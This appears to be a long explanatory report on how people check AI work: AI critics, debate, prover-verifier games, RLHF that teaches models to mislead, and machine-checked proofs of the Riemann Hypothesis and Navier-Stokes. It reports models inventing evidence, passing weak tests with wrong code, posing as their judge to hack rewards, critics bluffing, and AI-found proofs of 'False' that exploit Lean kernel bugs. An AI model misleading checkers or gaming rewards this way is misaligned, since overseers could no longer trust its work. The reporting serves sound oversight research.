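Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead. Reviewers caught it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries considered 71% of the critiques valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they did not. Reviewers with help wrote more critiques, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 and the number of invalid ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

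Saunders and colleagues also found that the model was better at telling that a summary was flawed than at stating the flaw, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The opponent in an obfuscated argument can similarly tell that the argument is flawed but struggles to state the flaw.

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique computer code, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

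CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

The model also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critique with more claims was more likely to include the real bug but also a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would help reviewers most. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than the model's.

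The critic also found problems that people had overlooked. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did the same for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem.

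Both critics are now outdated, and their catch rates are weak evidence about current models. Neither experiment measured how often a person without the relevant knowledge would believe an invented fault, which is what matters most to the official. In the code experiment, the raters saw a description of the known bug while they compared critiques, which helped them recognise which critiques were right.

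### Ruling on one claim

A long list of complaints can be as hard to judge as the original answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the task to judging a single claim that evidence could disprove. The method is designed to compare models on problems that people can no longer solve or mark.

Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions and answered one another's. The model that wrote a question then checked each answer for faults and had to support any claim of a fault with evidence, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow. It and the model that gave the answer could argue about the claim for up to five turns each. The other models then voted on the claim, and if they disagreed, a person ruled on only that claim. An answer counted as correct if no claim against it succeeded.

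A critic could also win by showing that an answer was obscure, meaning it left out steps the judge would need to check it in the time available. If the road authority adopted the same rule, a model that skipped a step in its load calculation would lose even if nobody could show that the step was wrong. The rule protects the official against arguments she can't check, but it also makes her reject some correct answers that the model explained badly.

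The human judges in this experiment all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and skip questions outside their competence. To test whether weaker judges could do the job, Marro and colleagues had each of the eight models rule on the claims. Even GPT-3.5, by far the worst of the eight at answering the questions, usually agreed with the human rulings, and using its rulings left the ranking of the models almost unchanged. This is encouraging, though a ranking can stay the same despite many mistakes in individual cases.

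Marro and colleagues also used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, in place of an answer key. By its judgement, the models answered 16% to 99% of the questions correctly, depending on the model, but it agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques. The models seem to have found errors much more easily than they avoided them.

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, GPT-5.4 found 160 pairs, or 4.2%, that contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each pair must have been wrongly accepted. The contradiction rate was 14% to 18% in pairs that included GPT-3.5's answers and at most 0.4% in pairs from the strongest models. This method misses any error that both answers share, and strong models may share more of their errors.

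### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tests what a critic adds when the judge can see the whole problem. A stronger model wrote an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, wrote whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge read only the first model's defence of its answer.

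The table shows how the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often judges who ruled correctly had done some checking of their own.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Change in score | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
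| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three judges improved, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Their false acceptance rates fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain on code fell from 14 points to 7.

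In those three pairs, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it read the answer alone. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge also did less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two problems because both occurred in the same two pairs. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule.

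All five stronger models were better at checking answers than at producing them, even where the critic did not help. This verification-generation asymmetry compares two abilities of the same model, but a critic is useful only if it is better at checking than the judge.

The judges who improved scored within three points of the critic, so they would have done about as well by copying its verdict. Their own checks would matter more if the critic tried to deceive them, but these critics could choose which side to take and were not trained to win.

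Most critics would know more engineering than the official, so they could teach her something, but she would find it harder to check what they say. If a critic says the load calculation uses the wrong formula, she may have to take its word for it, as the two unsuccessful judges often did.

### Prover-verifier games

A critic leaves the original answer unchanged. Another approach is to train the model to write more *legible* answers, which means a weaker checker can more easily tell whether the reasoning is correct.

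Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that ordinary training can make a model's solutions less legible. They rewarded a model only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes and took longer than with solutions from the model before this training.

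The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had four steps:

1. The verifier learns to score solutions from a mixture of right and wrong examples, using the known answers.
2. The prover solves a different set of problems. For each one, its instructions tell it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. A helpful prover earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for wrong solutions that convince it.
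4. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's examples and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The sneaky prover finds the wrong solutions most likely to fool the verifier, which then learns to recognise them. Without the sneaky prover, the helpful prover could learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on *d*, the difference between the verifier's score for a solution and its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

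- If *d* is positive and the solution fits the role, the reward is *d*.
- If *d* is positive and the solution does not fit the role, the reward is −*d*.
- If *d* is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

If a helpful prover writes a correct solution that the verifier scores 0.4 above average, the prover's reward is 0.4. A wrong solution with the same score gets a reward of −0.4, and a correct solution that the verifier scores below average gets −1. Training therefore strongly discourages the prover from writing solutions that it can't make clear to the verifier, even when they are correct.

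Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately, although the training had used only a small model as the checker. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's and were correct much more often.

The contractors judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately as the rounds went on, because its errors became subtler. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds, the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that model to train critics.

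The size of the verifier also mattered. A verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one trained with a ten-thousandth made training unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, possibly because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

### What legibility costs

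The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". The road authority might have to choose between a model that is right more often and one whose mistakes the official can find. If she will approve every recommendation anyway, she should prefer the more accurate model. The legible model is the better choice only if she catches enough of its errors to make up for its lower accuracy.

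The tax may be avoidable. One model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best, and a second could turn the result into an argument written for the checker. The argument might not describe how the first model reached its answer, but that wouldn't matter if the argument established the answer, just as a person can check the factors of 8,633 without knowing how someone found them.

Asking for a tidy layout does not have the same effect. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a model that was trained against a weaker AI judge and told to present its mathematical solutions in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than it did without the instruction, then fell quickly.

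The experiment with contractors covers only part of the official's problem. Most adults can solve school mathematics problems given enough time, so the contractors, who had 45 seconds, lacked time more than knowledge. A clearer load calculation would save the official time too, but she might still not know whether it used the right formula. The method also needs training problems with known answers, and the authority would have few of these for questions like "is there a safer option?"

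### Training on approval

If nobody knows the right answers, a developer can reward a model for answers that people approve of. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this, and the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts what people will like, as it did in GopherCite's training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects the people who check the answers.

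For the reading questions, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could see the passage, the model's answer and its argument. For the programming problems, ten students with experience in the language had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it.

Wen and colleagues trained two models on the reading questions, rewarding one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other based on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human judgements for the programming problems, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests like those a person would write.

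| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted their wrong answers far more often. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so both columns cover the same questions. People did not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

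The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence. In one case, a model made up quotations with economic statistics about academic publishing, and the reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Software that compared the quotations with the passage would have caught them, but not the arguments that relied on a subtle error about cause and effect.

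The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests for its problem. The original model's program passed 58%, but it often failed the first test a student tried.

Nobody told these models to mislead anyone, whereas researchers had instructed the single AI advisors to persuade people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, it improved at the task and misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models were small even for 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems, but stronger models would have more ways to exploit the same kind of reward.

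Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded their prover for being convincing, yet its correct solutions became easier to judge. The main difference is that they trained their verifier on the deceptive solutions, using the known answers, whereas Wen and colleagues kept their reward fixed while the model found its weaknesses. An authority that trained a model on its officials' approvals, without later finding out which approvals were mistakes, would repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment.

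### Debate as a training method

Developers increasingly use an AI judge to provide the reward, and a model can learn to exploit the judge too. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the task well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports that adding a critic can reduce it.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. In the debate version, the model being trained also played the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique.

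Without a critic, the author's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The author learned to add comments in which it posed as the judge or another participant. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the author did not develop these habits, and its accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers as the reward. The lasting accuracy matters more than the small two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

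The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Some of its objections identified steps that the author had skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem. If a critic objects to nearly every answer, the objection alone is almost no evidence of an error, so the judge has to rely on the content of the objection.

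When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic began to bluff and invent quotations. Letting the author reply then made the judge more reliable. But in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, replies made no measurable difference, and one critique produced nearly all the benefit. Those critics had not been trained to win, so they may have made fewer false claims for a reply to expose.

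The judge also had a harder task than in the experiment by Marro and colleagues. It had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still end with the right answer. So even after a critic found a real flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. If the judge ruled only on the flaw, it would avoid this, but it would also penalise right answers with mistakes in their reasoning.

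In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. This gave the author little to learn from, since it almost always lost, whether its answer was right or wrong. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. Even at 150 words, the critic sometimes used bold text and emphatic language to dominate the debate, though the author's accuracy did not suffer.

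The researchers expect models trained through debate to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. People may need similar protection, since the AI that out-argued elite debaters seems to have had an advantage because it wrote so much. However, a word limit also restricts an honest critic. It could tell the official in 150 words that the load calculation leaves out the crack in the third girder, but it might need several pages to show her why the crack matters.

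## A 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked by machine

Mathematicians can write a proof as code and have a simple program check every step, so the proof doesn't have to be short enough for a person to check. In November 2026, experts accepted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis because of this method, although no person had read it in full.

### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to one million. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that in 1896 mathematicians proved a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any number. For one million, a standard version of the formula gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498. The Riemann Hypothesis concerns how large the error in such estimates can become.

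In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked these errors to what is now called the zeta function. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have two parts and so can be plotted as points on a plane. The inputs for which the function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how far the count of primes strays from the estimate. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on one vertical line, where the first part of the number, called the real part, is one half. If this is true, the count of primes strays from the estimate as little as possible.

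Computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but there are infinitely many. The hypothesis covers every case, like the claim that no safer option exists for the bridge, so checking examples cannot prove it.

### Lean and its kernel

A *proof assistant* is software in which people write a proof as code and the computer checks every step. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, the mathematicians Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998 that they had proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that spheres cannot be stacked more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99% sure" that the proof was right. Hales then started a project to check it with a proof assistant, which lasted from 2003 to 2014.

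Lean, the proof assistant used in the Riemann case, has two layers. A large outer layer translates what a person or an AI model writes, including any shortcuts, into a very simple logical language. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks the translation step by step. Suppose a proof has shown that no even number above 2 is prime, and that 8,632 is even. The kernel will accept the conclusion that 8,632 is not prime, but if the proof contains no other grounds, it will reject the same conclusion about 8,633, even though that conclusion is true.

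Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can check whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. If the outer layer makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so people mainly have to trust the kernel. Most Lean proofs also use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts review.

### The proof and its author

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he published Lean code but no readable proof. In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His account of them came from a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense".

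The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take 201 days. Much of the code is unnecessary. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. Unnecessary material would be a serious fault in a justification for a human reader, but it doesn't make a formal proof invalid.

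Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the results of his own checks the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and declared "full confidence" in it in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They based their reasons on four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published nine days earlier. His Xena post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), explains what to ask before trusting such code, especially if an AI wrote it.

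### Does the formal statement match the claim?

The *formal statement* is the code that specifies what a machine-checked proof is supposed to prove. To show how it can be wrong, Buzzard gives two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. His code uses natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

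Lean compiles this statement, since a false claim can still be well formed, but it should not accept any proof of the statement. Buzzard says that any mathematician who knows Lean could read the two lines and spot the mistake.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the code correctly required positive numbers but also required *a* and *b* to be equal. The statement would then be true and have a short proof, because no fraction raised to a whole-number power of 3 or more equals 2. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the proof would settle almost nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem.

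Alpöge did not write the formal statement for the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib already contained one, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It covers every complex number *s* that meets three conditions:

- The zeta function returns zero at *s*.
- *s* is not equal to −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*.
- *s* is not 1.

The statement is that the real part of any such *s* is one half. The second condition excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It uses *n* + 1 because *n* can be zero, the same detail that makes Buzzard's version of Fermat wrong. The third condition excludes the one point where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics.

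The statement is this short only because Mathlib defines the zeta function elsewhere. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested whether other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis follow from the proof. Such a test can expose a faulty definition.

Other famous problems are much harder to state. When Buzzard wrote, just stating one version of the Hodge conjecture, another prize problem, took more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups.

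He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that it has been proved. This is reasonable for a theorem that claims a list is complete, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the statement false. But a successful proof is no evidence against a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove.

### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

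Compiling the code makes Lean check every file and report any error. This can require an unusually powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He refused to make any claim about the proof until the company gave him access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

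Dozens of people compiled the Riemann code and produced the same *export*, a file that contains the proof in the kernel's simple language. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error.

Lean code can compile and still prove something other than what it appears to prove. Lean lets authors redefine symbols, so someone could give "+" a new meaning under which "1 + 0 = 0" is true. An author could also add the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof, and then "prove" it in one line.

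To rule out the first problem, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the formal statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independently written tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Such tools need to be as reliable as the kernel. Rute (2025) had argued in a discussion among Lean users that developers should treat any wrongly confirmed match like a kernel bug.

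To rule out hidden assumptions, Sutherland listed the axioms behind the five main theorems in the code. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are general rules of reasoning, such as the rule that one may choose a member from any nonempty collection. None of these axioms is about primes or the zeta function. The five theorems include a broader version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

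### Is the proof valid?

The last question is whether every step follows, or whether the code passes only because of a fault in Lean. Sutherland ran several checkers, and the table shows their results as of 22:05 UTC on the day of the release.

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | All files, one at a time | Accepted |
| Lean's official kernel | The complete export | Still running |
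| nanoda | The complete export | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | The complete export | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | All files, one at a time | Accepted, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |

By the time of the joint statement, the official kernel and other checkers written in several programming languages had also checked the complete export. The export contains no executable code, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with these checks.

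Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a Claude model helped to test a proof that Claude had helped to find. The model could have misreported a result, but Sutherland published the files and logs, and other people ran their own checks on the same export. The checkers are conventional programs, not AI models.

### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels can contain mistakes too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel accepted it only because a check was missing. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement that Lean should never accept. Any claim follows from "False", so a kernel that accepts it can be made to accept any claim.

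skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the explanation that Lean's developers published in August. Lean lets users define new types of object in terms of existing ones. For some of these definitions the kernel built a simplified copy and checked only that. The copy could omit part of the original, and an invalid expression in the omitted part escaped inspection. Lean's outer layer would normally catch such an expression, so an attacker had to send it to the kernel directly. The developers released a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

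Checking the statement with comparator gave no protection, as the developers warned in the notes for that release (Lean (2026)). Nanoda did inspect the part that the official kernel missed, but a version only a week old contained an unrelated bug, and the Collatz proof got past both programs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a public report of nanoda's bug. Lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug because its programmers had copied that part of the design. Its agreement therefore added no evidence on this point, as with Goldman's expert who always copies a colleague.

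Lean (2026) published notes on 21 August that describe several more ways to make the kernel accept "False", some of which OpenAI's internal models had found. Nanoda also accepted one of the bogus proofs, while the developers believed that lean4lean did not have that fault. The Collatz bug had affected lean4lean but not nanoda. Someone who used only one extra checker could therefore have missed one of the two faults.

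Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with the August release, which contains these fixes. The con-leche checker and a related one, con-ron, each come with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is free of contradictions. These proofs address the worry that Lean's logic itself might be faulty. Comparing the results of programs built on that same logic would not reveal such a fault.

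Developers also compare checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test that Lean runs. In late November it covered 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. Nine accepted at least one of 97 deliberately invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97, while con-leche rejected 94 and declined to process the other three. These tests mostly measure how well a checker handles faults that somebody has thought of.

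Several independent checkers defend well against honest mistakes, but less well against a model that searches for a proof that passes them all. The Collatz proof exploited two faults at once, whether or not anyone had searched for the second. Checkers with published code are especially vulnerable because a model can study them in advance.

### What people still have to trust

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs have unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is nearly right, but the formal statement might also fail to express the Riemann Hypothesis. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, the code would prove something else even if every checker worked perfectly. Many people have used and reviewed Mathlib, so such a mistake is unlikely, but human judgement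 is the only protection against it.

The checkers also depend on the programs and machines that run them. In August, Lean's developers fixed a fault in how objects were tracked on computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. An attacker could have turned it into a proof of "False", and checking the Riemann proof requires a machine at least that large. Another fix replaced old versions of an arithmetic library that could give wrong results in rare cases. A random hardware error is less of a worry because it would have to affect many separate computers in the same way.

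Before the communities had finished checking the proof, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that it was correct, according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. His doubt was about whether the code proved the intended claim. After they had finished, Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of something being amiss was "approximately zero", according to Xataka. Neither figure comes from a measured error rate, because there are too few proofs of this kind to count how often a false one is accepted.

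### Shorter versions and the prize

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, as Techno-Science (2026) reports. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read, while the other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Both prove the same results. The next day Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, announced that the checkers had found no errors in the 76,000-line version.

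Checkers had already accepted the long version, so the short one adds little evidence that the steps are valid. But it makes the check easier to repeat and leaves less code in which a trick could be hidden. It is still not an explanation. Rubinstein has been writing one with help from several AI models, and a draft dated 22 November had 265 pages but lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

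Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, may provide separate evidence. He released an unfinished 900-page draft of a proof on the same day as Alpöge's code. He worked without AI and used a completely different approach. If his proof holds up, it will support the hypothesis even if every Lean checker is faulty. Masullo said the draft was not fit for submission.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but a successful computer check is not enough to win it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved.

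In early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete. No journal had yet published a complete account for human readers. The rules would delay an award for any solution, so the delay does not suggest that anyone has found an error.

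### What a non-mathematician could verify alone

If the road authority's official wanted to check the proof herself, she could follow Sutherland's instructions, which require no mathematics. She would download two files, one with the exported proof (7.7 gigabytes, expanding to about 62) and one with the statement it is supposed to prove. She would then compute a digital fingerprint of each file and compare it with the published one to confirm she had the same files as everyone else.

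She could then run con-leche on both. It needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than most personal computers have, but she could rent a suitable machine. On one that can run 64 tasks at once, the check takes less than four minutes. If it succeeds, and con-leche and the computer work properly, the exported proof is valid and proves the statement in the second file. She can't inspect con-leche herself, but she can repeat the check with programs by other authors.

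She would not have to trust Alpöge or Claude. She would learn nothing about why the hypothesis is true, but a yes-or-no ruling doesn't require that.

She could not answer the first of Buzzard's questions on her own. She could compare Mathlib's one-line statement with an encyclopedia entry and see that both mention zeros and one half. She could look up when the definition entered Mathlib, to confirm that nobody had written it to suit this proof. But she could not tell whether the function Mathlib calls "riemannZeta" is the one Riemann meant. She would have to ask a number theorist, who would need to read a few definitions but none of the proof's 17 million lines.

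## The Navier-Stokes proof whose text and machine-checked code differ

On 8 September 2026, about ten weeks before the Riemann proof arrived as code with no readable argument, OpenAI published a Navier-Stokes proof in two forms, a 166-page paper for people and Lean code for machines. The code confirms the theorem, but it proves some of the intermediate steps differently from the paper, so it does not confirm the paper's whole argument.

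### What OpenAI released

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the answer is no. In the company's example, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches until its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the equations would no longer describe one.

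About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof in roughly 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours producing and checking the Lean version.

The outside force is disputed. The official problem allows one, but Scientific American explains that most experts leave it out of the equations because they assumed it did not affect whether the motion breaks down. The proof therefore seems eligible for the prize only through what Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls a controversial loophole. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. The proof does not settle whether a fluid with no outside force can break down. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the official statement, but not whether that statement is the question mathematicians most wanted answered.

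Few people doubted the result itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argued that nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics, because anyone can check a Lean proof by machine. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said that the code had compiled and that his colleagues seemed to agree the result was correct. But the physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News, in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof "on the human side".

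### A wrong factorisation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined whether the Lean code supports the written argument. They begin with a theorem from school algebra, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. The theorem is true, but they gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a faulty proof of it:

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and neither factor is negative.

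Both parts are wrong. When *x* is 0, the left side equals 1 and the right side equals −1. The factor *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. The correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), does prove the theorem, because a square is never negative and *x* + 1 is not negative in this range.

They asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument as Lean code, but it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. Someone reading the faulty argument who heard that Lean had accepted "the proof" would conclude that the argument was sound.

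The way developers produce such code makes this likely. The AI receives a formal statement of the theorem and a written proof, and it revises its code until Lean accepts the code as a proof of the statement. Lean checks only the code, so it can't detect where the code differs from the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation will fail, and the AI can succeed only by departing from the written proof. The accepted code still helps a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it hides the error from a reader who wants to know whether the written argument works.

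The AI may also depart from a correct proof. When Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a valid argument about matrices, its code proved the same theorem by a different, shorter route.

### Four derivatives or five

One mismatch in the Navier-Stokes proof concerns Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result in OpenAI's paper. The lemma solves for a function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is a given function *F*. The proof needs a guarantee that this solution and its derivatives don't grow too large. The first derivative measures how fast a function changes, the second derivative measures how fast that rate changes, and so on.

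The paper claims that limits on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are enough to limit the first *m* derivatives of the solution. The closest result in the code uses *m* + 5. To limit the solution's first two derivatives, for example, the paper requires limits on six derivatives of *F* and the code requires limits on seven. The code therefore proves a weaker claim, since it needs a limit on one more derivative to reach the same conclusion.

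The code needs an extra derivative because its method differs from the paper's. Both versions break the functions into waves of ever higher frequency and add up their sizes. The total is finite only if the waves shrink fast enough, and each extra derivative of *F* that has a limit forces them to shrink faster. Solving for the new function uses up one derivative. The paper then uses three more to make the total finite, while the code applies a general result that requires four.

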